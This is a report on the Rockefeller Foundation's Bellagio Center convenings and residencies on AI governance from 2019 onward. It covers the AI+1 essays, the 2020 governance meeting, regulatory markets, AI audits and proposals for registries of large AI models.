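# The Rockefeller Foundation's Bellagio Center meetings and residencies on AI policy

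## The Bellagio Center and its month of meetings on AI in October 2019

The Bellagio Center is a conference and residency center on Lake Como in northern Italy. The Rockefeller Foundation, an American philanthropy based in New York, has run it since 1959. Since October 2019, the Foundation has repeatedly brought people there to discuss how societies should govern artificial intelligence (AI) and who should benefit from it. In this report, AI governance means the laws, institutions, standards and practices that steer how people build and use AI.

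Ella Walker, heiress to a whiskey fortune, gave the Foundation the center's site, her Villa Serbelloni, shortly before her death, for "purposes connected with the promotion of international understanding" (*Inside the Italian villa that launched some of the world’s great philanthropic programs*, 2023). The Foundation uses it for convenings and residencies. Convenings are invitation-only meetings of several days, some run by the Foundation and others hosted for outside organizations. Residents come for about four weeks to work on their own projects, alongside a small group of residents from other fields. According to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Bellagio Residents* (2018), the center had received more than 4,800 residents and 40,000 conference attendees since 1959.

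Residents normally apply. The 2019 call, which the Nigerian university ABUAD reposted as *The Rockefeller Foundation Bellagio Center Residency Competition*, invited academics, artists and practitioners to compete for places twice a year. For a convening, an organizer chooses the guests and so decides whose views will count.

The residency is itself the grant. In *Our Bellagio Center Residents*, the Rockefeller Foundation describes the stay as the support it provides and disclaims responsibility for what residents conclude in their projects.

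The Foundation's connection with AI is older than the Center. In August 1955 John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College, asked the Foundation to support a summer study of how to make machines use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. The Foundation gave $7,500, and the study took place in 1956. According to the Foundation's *Seventy Years After the Birth of AI, the Work Begins*, McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in that proposal. The Foundation's president, Rajiv Shah, instead credits the gathering in his foreword to the Foundation's *AI+1* (2020), a collection of essays by participants in the 2019 meetings.

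### The plan for the month

Hunter Goldman, then a director of innovation at the Foundation, announced "A Month of AI in Bellagio" in the week it began. Goldman wrote in *We're Designing a Responsible AI Future* that the Foundation had consulted experts for months before putting together three week-long conferences and a month-long residency, with guests from technology, the public sector, the social sciences and the arts. He gave no budget and mentioned no outside funder, so the Foundation presumably paid.

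Before the 2019 month on AI, the Rockefeller Foundation had worked with ideas42, a behavioral science organization, on a Bellagio residency for a group of residents who shared the theme of behavior change. Claudia Juech, who spoke for the Foundation about that program, was by 2019 the head of a different foundation and a contributor to *AI+1*.

The meetings aimed to produce a shared vision of how AI could serve social goals and people's well-being. Each conference was to address its own set of questions, and the first was also to frame the rest of the month. Goldman listed three of the first conference's topics: algorithmic bias, the institutions a society would need to govern AI, and "what it means to be a human with agency" once machines take part in decisions. Algorithmic bias is the tendency of an automated system to treat some groups systematically worse than others, for example in credit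 scoring.

Goldman wanted the meeting to produce projects as well as discussion. Experts from different fields would criticize ideas while they were still taking shape, which should improve them. Participants with expertise and influence would then champion the ideas after returning home, making them more likely to be carried out. Goldman did not expect a "first wave of deliverables" until 30 days after the conference closed on 12 October, or 11 November at the earliest. The announcement does not specify what would count as a deliverable, who would pay for the projects, or whether anyone at the Foundation would check on them later.

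The Foundation's own account of the results is short. Zia Khan, its senior vice president of innovation, wrote in the introduction to *AI+1* that participants had recruited one another to existing projects and started new ones within a few days, but he did not name any of the projects. Goldman wrote at the end of the volume that the convening had left "more questions than answers" and promised a further meeting on governance. This was a more modest result than the one Goldman had announced in October, partly because of the pandemic. Khan recalled in the Foundation's *Bellagio Bulletin* (2023) that Covid-19 forced the Center to close soon after the gathering.

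### Who came

The best evidence for the date of the first conference is Arora (2019), *Rockefeller Foundation Workshop on Responsible AI Futures*, by Payal Arora, a digital anthropologist who was a guest. It dates the conference to 9 to 12 October, which makes the "week-long" conference four days long. Arora gives the title as "Designing a Responsible AI Future", but the Foundation's later profiles of guests use "Designing a Future for AI in Society". These may be two names for one meeting, or the Foundation may have later applied the second title to the whole program.

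No full guest list seems to be public. The names below come mostly from the "Contributors and Residents" biographies in *AI+1*, which don't separate the two groups. The last four come from Arora's post and from profiles the Foundation published in 2023. Affiliations are those of 2019 and 2020.

| Participant | Field | Main affiliation |
|---|---|---|
| Amir Baradaran | Art using AI and augmented reality | Columbia University |
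| Tim Davies | Open data policy | Practical Participation, a British consultancy |
| Maya Indira Ganesh | Research on machine autonomy and culture | Leuphana University, Germany |
| Nils Gilman | History, political and social institutions | Berggruen Institute, Los Angeles |
| Claudia Juech | Philanthropy, data projects for nonprofits | Cloudera Foundation, Silicon Valley |
| Hilary Mason | Data science | Accel Partners; founder of Fast Forward Labs |
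| Sarah Newman | Installation art | metaLAB, Harvard University |
| Tim O'Reilly | Technology publishing | O'Reilly Media |
| Jake Porway | Data science for nonprofits | DataKind |
| Marietje Schaake | Technology policy; former member of the European Parliament | Stanford University |
| Katarzyna Szymielewicz | Human rights law | Panoptykon Foundation, Poland |
| Stefaan Verhulst | Data governance | GovLab, New York University |
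| Richard Whitt | Technology law; formerly at Google | Mozilla Foundation and Georgetown Law |
| Andrew Zolli | Humanitarian uses of satellite images | Planet |
| Payal Arora | Digital anthropology | Erasmus University Rotterdam |
| Ronaldo Lemos | Technology law | Institute for Technology & Society, Rio de Janeiro |
| Mariana Mazzucato | Economics | University College London |
| Tobias Rees | Philosophy | Berggruen Institute, Los Angeles |

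Mazzucato is on the list because two other guests say she was there. In the Rockefeller Foundation's *Marietje Schaake on Unchecked AI as a Threat to Democracy*, Schaake recalls meeting her at Bellagio, and in the foundation's *Tim O’Reilly on the Attention Economy*, O'Reilly calls her a fellow attendee.

The Rockefeller Foundation's retrospective *Designing a Future for AI in Society* (2023) also lists the anthropologist Mary Gray and Danil Mikhailov, the head of the nonprofit data.org, among the participants of 2019, but it may have been wrong to include them. The Foundation's *Mary L. Gray on the Power of AI Access for All* mentions only a residency in September 2022, and its *Data.org’s Perry Hewitt and Danil Mikhailov in Conversation* places Mikhailov at a convening in November 2022. Either could have made an earlier visit. But the Foundation's profiles of Lemos and Schaake list two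 visits each, so the absence of a 2019 visit from Gray's profile looks more like an error in the retrospective list than an omission from the profile.

There is almost no public record of the second and third conferences. Goldman's announcement describes the questions for the first week only, and neither the Foundation nor any guest appears to have published a program, guest list or account of the other two. In *AI+1* and again in 2023, the Foundation wrote of 2019 as if there had been a single convening. The only sign that there were more is in *Tobias Rees on AI’s Potential to Explore New Types of Intelligence*, where the Foundation says Rees attended "multiple Bellagio convenings on AI" that year. Rees also recalls that nearly everyone there came from the humanities or the arts. That does not match the data scientists, lawyers and technology executives in the table, so he may be describing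 a different week, or the residency. At least one more conference probably took place, but what it covered is unknown.

The residents are a little easier to identify, and three names are reasonably certain. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Bellagio Dialogues* confirms that Sarah Newman was a resident in 2019, and Newman's biography at metaLAB at Harvard gives the more specific title "2019 Rockefeller AI Resident Fellow". Newman's art project *Moral Labyrinth*, which concerns how people experience agency in a society full of technology, is close to one of Goldman's three topics. The evidence for Maya Indira Ganesh is a biography, reposted as Coursalytics' *Maya Indira Ganesh*, that mentions a "thematic residency on AI (2019)" at the Center.

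Tobias Rees was an unusual resident. His employer, the Berggruen Institute, announced in *Tobias Rees Selected as a Rockefeller Foundation Resident to Study the Future* that he would hold a residency with the Foundation for 2019–2020, far longer than four weeks, and that his duties included helping the Foundation to "brainstorm and build" a program on AI and society. He was therefore partly a guest of the Foundation and partly its adviser. There were probably other residents whom the Foundation has not named.

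### Arora's criticism and Khan's admission

Arora posted her brief account soon after the first conference ended, and called the event "very informative". But she complained that the guests, though varied in discipline and focus, came "primarily from the Anglo-Saxon region", and that American concerns therefore dominated the conversation. She wrote that the discussion leaned toward decentralizing technology and the harm that facial recognition, financial technology and similar innovations can do.

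Arora accepts that accountability matters. Her point is that the priorities change in places where resources are scarce. There, the merging of many services into one large platform can look like an efficient way to reach people and to handle everyday governance, where an American critic would see a dangerous concentration of power. Close ties between companies and the state can look like part of a development strategy. Above all, she writes, many users in such places are enthusiastic about new technology, which is "quite the opposite" of the mood in the global north. A discussion that starts from harm will tend to pass over what these users hope to get from AI. (Arora later returned to Bellagio as a resident.)

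The surviving names largely support Arora's account of who attended. Of the fourteen contributors to *AI+1*, eleven had their main affiliation in the United States and three in Europe. None worked at an institution in the Global South, the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. Affiliation is a crude measure, since Schaake is Dutch and had only just left the European Parliament, and Davies had led a research network on open data in developing countries. "Anglo-Saxon" is therefore somewhat too narrow, and Arora's later phrase, "Europeans and Americans", fits better. The Rockefeller Foundation also records that Ronaldo Lemos, a Brazilian lawyer who lives and works in Brazil, attended a 2019 convening. His attendance is consistent with her claim about where guests "primarily" came from, and he may not have been there in the same week as Arora.

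Her account of the discussion is harder to check, because nobody seems to have published minutes. Goldman's plan offers mixed evidence. The stated aim was to promote well-being and maximize AI's net benefit, which leaves plenty of room for discussing opportunities. But the topics Goldman listed were bias, institutions of control and threatened agency, and none of them covers what AI could do for people with few doctors, banks or teachers nearby.

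Rees also thought, independently, that worry had taken up too much of the conversation, but his objection to the pessimism was philosophical and had nothing to do with geography. He remembers a guest from the European Commission who held that nobody should build systems that humans cannot fully control and understand. When Rees objected that this was not so easy, the guest replied, "Then don't build them." Rees found the "fear of change" among the guests "a bit shocking".

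Arora's argument has a weakness too. She treats enthusiasm for technology as the typical outlook of users outside the rich countries, but enthusiasm is poor evidence about harm, because people can be keen on a lending app that overcharges them. And not everyone from the Global South who works on these questions leans toward optimism. When the Rockefeller Foundation interviewed Lemos in 2023, he hoped that AI would widen participation in economic and social development, but he also feared that it would cut jobs, lower pay and concentrate capital. A broader guest list might have produced different worries, not just fewer.

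Khan's introduction to *AI+1* comes closest to a reply. Khan wrote that the convening was "far from perfect" and that the Foundation did not have "every voice we needed in the room" or the time to explore every topic. It is unusual for a host to admit gaps in its guest list in the opening pages of its own publication. However, Khan does not mention Arora and may not have had her post in mind.

Khan's acknowledgment only partly answers Arora. He does not say which voices were missing, so a reader could as easily think of trade unions or AI companies as of Africa or South Asia. He describes the group's range by profession (technologists, philosophers, economists, lawyers, artists, philanthropists), a kind of diversity Arora had already granted. He also treats the gaps as the result of missing participants and too little time. Arora's deeper objection was to the starting point of the discussion,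 and more time on the same questions would not have addressed it.

The book was also a chance to make up for some of what the meeting had lacked. Khan explains that the Foundation asked fourteen participants for essays to "convey the breadth of the conversation". Neither Arora nor Lemos is among the fourteen, and it is not known whether the Foundation approached them.

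## The AI+1 essays and the AI governance meeting of December 2020

*AI+1* came out in mid-2020, with ten written pieces and a series of questions by the artist Sarah Newman. Khan called the Rockefeller Foundation's volume a "notebook of ideas" that was "neither comprehensive nor prescriptive", and its fourteen contributors made no joint recommendations. The foundation was firmer on the book's accompanying web page, where one of three themes was that self-regulation "simply isn't enough". Yet in a July 2020 post it asked for a regulatory framework and added that this did not necessarily mean more regulation. The contributors disagree about whether more regulation is needed.

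### O'Reilly on governing by outcomes

In the opening essay, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly compares search engines and newsfeeds to a child's coin-sorting bank. They sort what comes in by its attributes, people learn to fool them, and their owners add new tests. O'Reilly thinks any fixed set of rules will fail because online content never stops changing. He proposes that people choose an outcome, measure whether the system is achieving it, and change the rules as often as needed.

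He distinguishes "microgovernance", the constant updating of algorithms and models, from "macro-governance", the choice of the outcome those algorithms optimize. In his view, technology companies have become good at the first but still struggle with the second.

Facebook is O'Reilly's main example. The company's stated mission was to bring the world closer together. Software cannot optimize a mission statement, so someone has to translate it into an objective function, a quantity for the software to maximize. Facebook chose engagement, measured by how long people stayed and how many posts they read, liked and answered. Its designers believed that more engagement would mean closer friendships. O'Reilly says it produced division and addictive behavior instead, though he cites no study for this. Facebook then got better at removing hate speech and fake news, which is microgovernance, but its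 software still optimized for engagement.

Formally, a company's executives choose the outcome. But O'Reilly points out that Facebook's value depends on growth in users and usage, so a measure that was better for users but reduced their time on the site would cost the company money. He describes the stock market as the machine really in charge, because it rewards executives for profit and little else. He wants to rebuild that machine around "human flourishing".

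O'Reilly says that the interests of users and society should shape the choice, but he gives no procedure for making it, and "human flourishing" is at least as hard to turn into a number as bringing the world closer together. A legislature that picked a measure would have the same trouble expressing its goal as a number that Facebook's engineers had.

### Who gets to see and use the data

Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, argues that legislators, regulators, judges and journalists don't know which outcomes companies have chosen because companies use trade-secret protection to conceal them. Without that knowledge, outsiders can hardly judge those choices. She wants independent officials to see training data, successive versions of an algorithm, and records of what its designers intended. The officials would also need technical training to understand this material.

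Schaake favors "qualified transparency" over publishing everything. Under this idea, which she borrows from the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, scrutiny increases with the amount of data a company processes and its effect on the public. A school system that uses children's data would get close inspection, and factory software that checks the color of paint would get much less. She also thinks the debate about bias starts in the wrong place, because facial recognition may violate privacy even when it works as intended. She would settle that question before trying to make the technology equally accurate for everyone.

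Schaake disagrees most sharply with the data scientist Hilary Mason, although neither addresses the other. Schaake notes that corporate leaders at Davos were asking for rules, and takes this as a sign that they were beginning to see why governance matters. Mason, in a conversation with Jake Porway, sees such requests as an attempt to "entrench their advantage". She says that if every AI model needed a million-dollar review, global companies would pay for it but start-ups could not. Schaake's sliding scale would help only those small companies whose products do little harm. Mason is open to some regulation, and likes the idea of legal rights to move one's data and to learn when a company has sold it.

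Katarzyna Szymielewicz, Richard Whitt and Amir Baradaran find regulation neither fast nor forceful enough, and propose giving users somebody who works for them. Their plan has three parts:

- Platforms would separate the storage of personal data from its analysis, and open a standard interface through which people could check their data, move it, or let someone else analyze it.
- Each user could appoint a "digital fiduciary", an agent with legal duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. The authors compare it to a home buyer's own agent, as opposed to the seller's agent who claims to serve both sides.
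- Eventually a personal AI assistant would do much of this work, for instance by blocking sensors, filtering news or disputing a lender's automated decision.

They admit that the plan was not ready even for a prototype. The plan also depends on something they distrust, because "regulations or market forces" would have to compel platforms to open the interface, and a regulator would have to define it. They don't explain who would pay the fiduciaries.

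Stefaan Verhulst worries less about the misuse of data than about the failure to use it. He wants companies to share data with public agencies and researchers in partnerships he calls data collaboratives. In one such partnership in Santiago, the Chilean government, a telecommunications operator, a university and others studied how the city's design affects women and girls. Verhulst proposes that each company appoint a "chief data steward", reporting to its chief executive and board, to find such uses. This employee would decide which data the company shares, whereas Szymielewicz and her co-authors would give most of that control to the person the data is about.

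Tim Davies looks at an earlier stage, the design of the forms used to collect data. If a form offers only two genders, no algorithm can later recover what people would have answered. Whether companies must give their registration number when they apply for a public contract also affects what an analyst can find out. Davies therefore asks for broad participation in writing data standards, and warns that an overly complicated standard may drive some groups out of data sharing.

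The only detailed case from a poor country is Claudia Juech's account of a tablet app that guides health workers in Burkina Faso through the diagnosis of sick children. The charity Terre des hommes won approval in 2011 to begin in 39 health centers. By January 2020, about 1,150 clinics, or 70 percent of those in the country, were using the app. Juech credits the charity's long relationship with the government and its attention to what each group of users wanted, rather than the algorithm. She gives no figures for children's health. Her foundation funded the charity, whose staff reviewed the text.

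### Metaphors, and two calls for new institutions

Nils Gilman and Maya Indira Ganesh argue that people cannot avoid metaphors when they think about something new, but should know what each one hides. In 1965 American officials debated whether Vietnam was more like Munich, which meant escalation, or more like Korea, which meant staying out of a quagmire, and both comparisons misled them. Calls for "an FDA for AI" imply that a government agency would inspect and approve products, while "an MPAA for AI", after the film industry's trade association, implies self-regulation. Both phrases make AI sound like one industry, but it is a general-purpose technology used in many. Gilman and Ganesh add that metaphors differ between countries, so governments negotiating a treaty may start from different ideas of what they are regulating.

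Mason mentions a human override, a common remedy, as one possible layer of responsible AI. Ganesh's separate essay casts doubt on that remedy by describing the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The car's safety driver was there to take over if the machine failed, but she wasn't watching and had spent 34 percent of her time looking at her phone.

In his introduction to *AI+1*, Khan writes that current rule-making systems are "not up to the task" and that the world needs new ones, much as it developed the Bretton Woods system to manage monetary relations after the Second World War. Bretton Woods was an agreement among governments that created the International Monetary Fund and tied currencies to the dollar. The comparison conveys the scale of Khan's ambition, but an agreement among states would cover less of the problem for AI, because private companies build most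 advanced AI, whereas governments already controlled their currencies. Khan doesn't say which parts of the Bretton Woods model he would keep.

In the closing essay, Hunter Goldman asks who will answer for machines' decisions, how those decisions will affect inequality, and how law should treat memory and emotion that people and machines create together. He starts from the premise that people now deal with a party that has "no agenda of its own". O'Reilly would surely object, since he argues that the machine carries its owner's agenda. Goldman planned the promised further meeting for later in 2020, when a group would identify the main issues of the next ten years and begin mapping a system of governance.

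### The meeting of 4 December 2020

The Foundation ran that meeting online with Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences and the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, which studies technology and society. The Foundation's grant record, *The Governing Council of the University of Toronto 2020*, lists $210,000 for the Toronto institute to prepare papers and organize a virtual meeting.

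In his letter to participants, Khan traced the initiative to the 2019 convening, where he said there was a "strong consensus" on the need for AI governance. Governments, companies and international bodies had by then produced many lists of ethical principles. Khan asked the group to move past them to "new ideas, solutions, and practices", and to help build a new field. He sent six papers to read beforehand, covering basic concepts, the history of AI governance, the trustworthiness of AI, global regulatory institutions, current initiatives and regulatory markets.

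The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Innovating AI Governance* (2020) sets out a six-hour program. The Stanford center led the first session, in which small groups discussed what success would look like and which questions needed research. The Toronto institute led the second, a design exercise meant to turn problems into practical proposals. The organizers aimed to set up three to five projects, with staff, resources and a plan for evaluation, after a further workshop.

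The Schwartz Reisman Institute's materials also include the participants' biographies, among them those of Schaake, Gilman, Whitt and Juech from the 2019 group. The biographies show that Şerife Wong, an artist whose collage of AI images Gilman and Ganesh discuss in their essay, was also a Bellagio resident on AI. Mary Gray and Danil Mikhailov took part too, which may be why the Foundation later listed them among the 2019 guests. Many others came from funders such as Bloomberg Philanthropies, the Wellcome Trust and Google.org. Nearly everyone worked for an organization in North America or Britain, so the meeting did little to add the voices missing in 2019.

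The Rockefeller Foundation's *Bold action and novel approaches* collects ideas from the meeting, including regular audits, a new oversight agency, government purchasing limited to approved AI, and Whitt's personal AIs. Participants wanted to start from specific uses, because automated cars and bail decisions raise different problems. The paper again mentions Bretton Woods, this time alongside the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber. The Foundation didn't choose among the ideas and asked whether the world might need "all of the above".

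### Regulatory markets

One idea from the reading list has since reached legislatures. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) proposed that companies be required to buy regulation from private suppliers licensed by the government. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor and economist, directed the Toronto institute, and Jack Clark was policy director at the AI company OpenAI. Both attended the December meeting. The briefing for participants, *What are regulatory markets?* (Jankovic, 2020), came from Hadfield's own institute and named no critics.

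Hadfield and Clark start from a dilemma. Governments lack the money and expertise to write good technical rules for AI, and their rules age quickly. If they leave the work to industry, however, companies end up making decisions about values that belong to the public, a problem that Hadfield and Clark, in *Regulatory Markets*, their longer paper, call a "democratic deficit". Their model divides the work as follows:

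1. The government decides what regulation must achieve. This can be a number, such as a limit on how often a bank's system approves fraudulent payments, or a principle, such as no unjustified difference in how hiring software treats different groups.
2. Private regulators, either businesses or nonprofits, develop methods for achieving it and apply for a license. To regulate hiring software, an applicant would have to show the government that its methods prevent discrimination.
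3. Companies that build or use the AI in question must sign a contract with a licensed regulator, but can choose which one.
4. The regulator imposes its requirements on the company. Its power to do so, and to collect fines, comes from the contract and from government authorization, as *Regulatory Markets* (2023) explains.

The government continues to supervise the regulators. Competition is supposed to reward regulators that achieve the required outcome at the lowest cost, and so attract money and talent to inventing better methods.

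The obvious danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Clark and Hadfield discuss this and give two bad precedents. Before the financial crisis of 2008, credit rating agencies took fees from the issuers of the securities they rated, and gave high ratings to many that later failed. The American aviation authority delegated to Boeing part of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019. They find more hopeful lessons in the private certification of medical devices and in British legal services, where approved bodies regulate lawyers.

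They reply that a private regulator keeps its license only if it achieves the outcomes the government sets, so one that attracted clients by being lax would miss its targets and lose its business. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes a related model, similarly argues in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* that the state's power to withdraw a license distinguishes this approach from self-regulation.

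The reply works where harm is frequent and easy to count, as with payment fraud. It is much weaker for rare disasters, because a lax regulator could look successful for years before anything went wrong. It also assumes that a government with too little expertise to regulate AI can still judge how well a private regulator does it. O'Reilly's Facebook problem also applies, since regulators will work toward whatever the government measures. *Both eyes open* (2023), a formal model of such markets, examines the incentives that governments could offer regulators to be vigilant, and raises the question of whether AI companies might buy the start-ups that regulate them.

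By 2026 American legislators were calling the private bodies "independent verification organizations". AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes four efforts:

| Place | Proposal or law | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Congress | The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers of advanced AI hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers | Introduced in the House in July |
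| California | SB 813 would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met an accredited private body's standards | Failed |
| Connecticut | A pilot allows the state to approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates help a company in court without fully protecting it | Enacted in spring |
| Virginia | A state commission studies the model | Under study |

The federal bill is the closest to Hadfield and Clark's design, because the largest developers would have to hire a verifier. California's bill relied on a reward instead. That resembles a version by the policy writer Dean Ball, described in *Liability for misuse of models*, in which developers opt in to certification. Hadfield still backed the California bill. She and Andrew Freedman of Fathom argued on Fathom's *The Cognitive Revolution Podcast* that it could start a "race to the top".

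The essay in AI Frontiers repeats the old objection that developers would typically select and pay their own verifiers. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that insurers would lose their own money if they judged a risk badly. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) find that proposals concentrate on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models and neglect the many organizations that merely adopt AI, where harm depends on how people use it.

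None of these accounts credits the December meeting with the idea. Hadfield and Clark's first paper had appeared eleven months earlier, so the meeting gave an audience to an idea that already existed.

### The projects that followed

The organizers had planned a two-day workshop for February 2021 but instead held a six-week series from 23 March to 29 April, described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *A solutions-oriented workshop series*. Teams developed a proposal, presented it to a panel, revised it and pitched it to an organization that had agreed to test it. The reading list covered topics including immigration, certification, pandemics and the future of data.

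The clearest result is the AI Audit Challenge, a competition at Stanford for tools that help outsiders check AI systems for illegal discrimination. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New AI Audit Challenge seeks designs for detecting bias in AI systems* traces the challenge directly to a team in the spring workshops. Clark, Schaake and the Stanford political scientist Rob Reich chaired the competition, which offered $71,000 in prizes. The Foundation paid Stanford $109,659 to develop it, according to the grant record *The Board of Trustees of the Leland Stanford Junior University 2021*.

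Stanford HAI's *AI Audit Challenge* describes the four entries that won jury awards in 2023. One was a program that tested a Google language service every week and published the results. Another let people without technical training audit a system that detects toxic comments. A third, HateCheck, had more than 36,000 test cases in 11 languages for software that detects hate speech. Its creators had already published the work at leading conferences, so in that case the competition rewarded an existing tool.

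The institute also credits the workshops with a model for sharing data between providers and with an initiative to certify responsible AI. There seems to be no public account of what became of the data model. The claim about certification is doubtful. *Independent Certification Working Group Launched for Advancing Ethical and Responsible AI* (2020), a press release from the nonprofit AI Global, announced a certification project by AI Global, the World Economic Forum and the Schwartz Reisman Institute on 1 December 2020, three days before the governance meeting and almost four months before the workshops. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's announcement doesn't mention the Rockefeller Foundation. The workshops did not start the project, but they may well have helped it along, since certification was one of their topics and AI Global's director, Ashley Casovan, had attended the December meeting.

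The certification partners had expected to create a globally recognized mark within 12 to 18 months. In April 2024 they instead published a report, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification*, which described the system for certifying AI as "almost ready but not running yet". Few customers were demanding certificates, and it was uncertain whether the technical standards were ready. The working group also found that nobody had settled whether the purpose of certification was safety, trustworthiness, efficiency or profit, and it asked governments to decide.

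## Residents working on AI, and the Foundation's return to the subject after ChatGPT

In August 2023, about nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Rockefeller Foundation devoted most of a special issue of its newsletter, the *Bellagio Bulletin*, to AI. The issue included eleven interviews on the subject with alumni of the Bellagio Center. Zia Khan wrote in his opening note that the Foundation was "redoubling its efforts around AI".

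Khan linked this effort to ChatGPT, but the Center had returned to AI before ChatGPT was released. Mary Gray and the artist Stephanie Dinkins were residents in September 2022, and Gillian Hadfield was a resident the same year. All three had projects on AI. During 2022 the Foundation also sought applicants for a separate 2023 track, the *Governance and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Residency*, for people working to keep AI from worsening inequality and bias.

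### A registry for AI models

Hadfield made the most concrete proposal in the Bulletin. In her interview with the Rockefeller Foundation, she says countries should at least have national registry offices, so that governments always know who is building powerful models. She argues that scientists used to publish most of their advances, whereas AI companies keep their research secret under intellectual property law. She compares the registry to car registration. If officials discovered bad behavior, they would have a "lever to pull." They could investigate and then, for example, forbid a company to sell its technology to a particular buyer.

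She had already published the idea with Tim O'Reilly. On 12 July 2023, some weeks before the Bulletin, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, released a detailed version by Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was then Carnegie's president. The plan has three parts:

1. Each government sets a threshold of size and capability, and keeps a registry of the models above it. The authors suggest a threshold slightly above GPT-4, the OpenAI model that had impressed them that spring.
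2. Developers must tell the registry, in confidence, how large a model is, how they trained it, what data they used and what they know it can do. They don't hand over the model or the data files.
3. Nobody may deploy or use an unregistered model if it is above the threshold. Customers can therefore ask a developer for proof of registration.

The third rule makes the registry enforceable, because a developer that files a deceptive report would at least lose its registration, and its model would then be illegal to use. Otherwise the plan requires little of companies. Hadfield and colleagues wanted only confidential disclosure at first, with licensing as a possible later step, whereas the European Union's draft AI Act would have put details of models in a public database and added other requirements.

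They expect most registrants to be harmless, and hope that the rule will expose the people who evade it. That seems plausible for models that companies sell openly. The rule would do much less about someone who downloads a model and runs it in private, because no customer would ask for the paperwork. The suggested threshold is also outdated. A great many models now exceed GPT-4, so a registry would have to keep raising the threshold or it would fill up with ordinary products.

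Hadfield, who has since moved to Johns Hopkins University, was still making the case in February 2026. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) discusses registering the most advanced models alongside regulatory markets, and adds a scheme to register and identify AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. According to AI Frontiers' *Gillian Hadfield*, such IDs are meant to make agents accountable to the legal and financial systems.

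The Carnegie article doesn't mention Bellagio. O'Reilly had been a guest there in 2019, and Hadfield's residency project in 2022 was "Reinventing global governance for AI", so she may well have worked on the registry there. But neither has said so in these publications. The Bulletin publicized a proposal that was already in print.

### What the other alumni wanted

In his own interview with the Rockefeller Foundation, O'Reilly is more cautious about regulation. He thinks people don't yet understand AI well enough to regulate it effectively, so the first rules should increase that understanding. He wants companies to publish the "operating metrics" they use to run their systems, in regular reports like those on their finances. Officials would learn from a registry who is building a model, but from O'Reilly's reports they would also learn what its owner is trying to achieve with it, the question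 he had raised about Facebook in *AI+1*.

Marietje Schaake and Mary Gray want more people to have this kind of information than would see it in confidential filings with a government office. Schaake told the Rockefeller Foundation that academic researchers, as well as regulators, need access, and that even some engineers inside the companies had told her they struggle to understand their products. Gray wants developers to disclose what data they used, what they left out and who made that decision.

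In the Rockefeller Foundation's interview, Gray says that AI learns from digital traces of how people make decisions, so it misses people who leave none. She includes many oral cultures and all users of sign languages in this group. She also asks whether people who gave their data understood what they were agreeing to, and wants anyone who profits from a model to keep monitoring it after release, which would include her employer, Microsoft. As a precedent, she cites medical researchers, who accepted strict rules for trials only after losing public trust in the 1960s and 1970s.

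In the Rockefeller Foundation's retrospective on the 2019 convening, Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which funds uses of AI for social purposes, wanted developers to test models before release for their effects on "people's lives, practices, and communities". He doesn't say there who would do the testing or what would happen to a model that failed. Effects on communities are hard to test for in advance because they depend on who uses the model and for what. The Rockefeller Foundation's longer interview with him, *Vilas Dhar on Transforming Power Through AI*, is mostly about power. Dhar points out that almost 3 billion people are offline, and fears that those who already control AI will monopolize it while everyone else finds the subject too complex to discuss.

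The same page lists Dhar as a guest at the 2019 meeting "AI + Philanthropy: Better Giving in the Data Age". This may have been one of the two little-known conferences in the Month of AI, but the page gives only the year.

Ronaldo Lemos, the Brazilian lawyer, was the least interested in a single solution. In the Rockefeller Foundation's *Ronaldo Lemos on the Value of Divergent Approaches to Governing AI*, he welcomes competing legal frameworks because nobody yet knows which will work. He cites China's new rules for generative AI, although the retrospective in the same issue said no country had adopted AI regulations yet. He expects job losses to reach São Paulo, Nairobi, Maputo and Kerala before New York or San Francisco, but gives no evidence for that order. He doubts that ethical standards would help much, because "an ethical AI could still mean you lose your job."

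Lemos also says that states can do very little alone, as they have found with taxation. That is hard to reconcile with his hopes for national experiments. A large market such as China can make foreign companies follow unusual rules, but companies might leave a small market, and Lemos doesn't explain what a small country should do then.

Schaake complained that technology policy was "Western-centric", and in 2023 she organized a Bellagio convening on emerging technologies outside the rich countries. Guests from the Global South and elsewhere discussed setting up a permanent center at Stanford for research and teaching on the subject. When she gave the interview, the plan was an outline and still needed money.

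### How the Foundation chooses residents

The Rockefeller Foundation's *Bellagio Center Residency Program Application FAQ* describes the selection process for 2027 residencies. Applicants first answer a screening questionnaire and submit a short expression of interest. The Foundation invites some of them to make a full application, which includes a video of up to 90 seconds. Outside experts in the applicant's subject score the application on impact, clarity, expertise and influence. The Foundation then interviews a smaller group by video call before choosing the residents. Each cohort has at most 14 residents, who stay for 26 days.

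Residencies are not open to US government officials, people with close ties to the Foundation, anyone who has been a resident in the past five years, or anyone who has already had two residencies. Employees of other governments may be eligible if the Foundation's lawyers agree. Residents may not lobby during their stay, because American tax law restricts what a charitable foundation can pay for. A resident can therefore write a book on how to regulate AI but cannot campaign for a particular bill.

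The rules favor established people. The questionnaire includes questions about awards and an "influential professional network", applicants with ten years in their field tend to do better, and everyone must apply in English. Even so, the residents are more varied than the 2019 guests appear to have been. According to the Rockefeller Foundation (2024), nearly half of the 2024 class came from the Global South.

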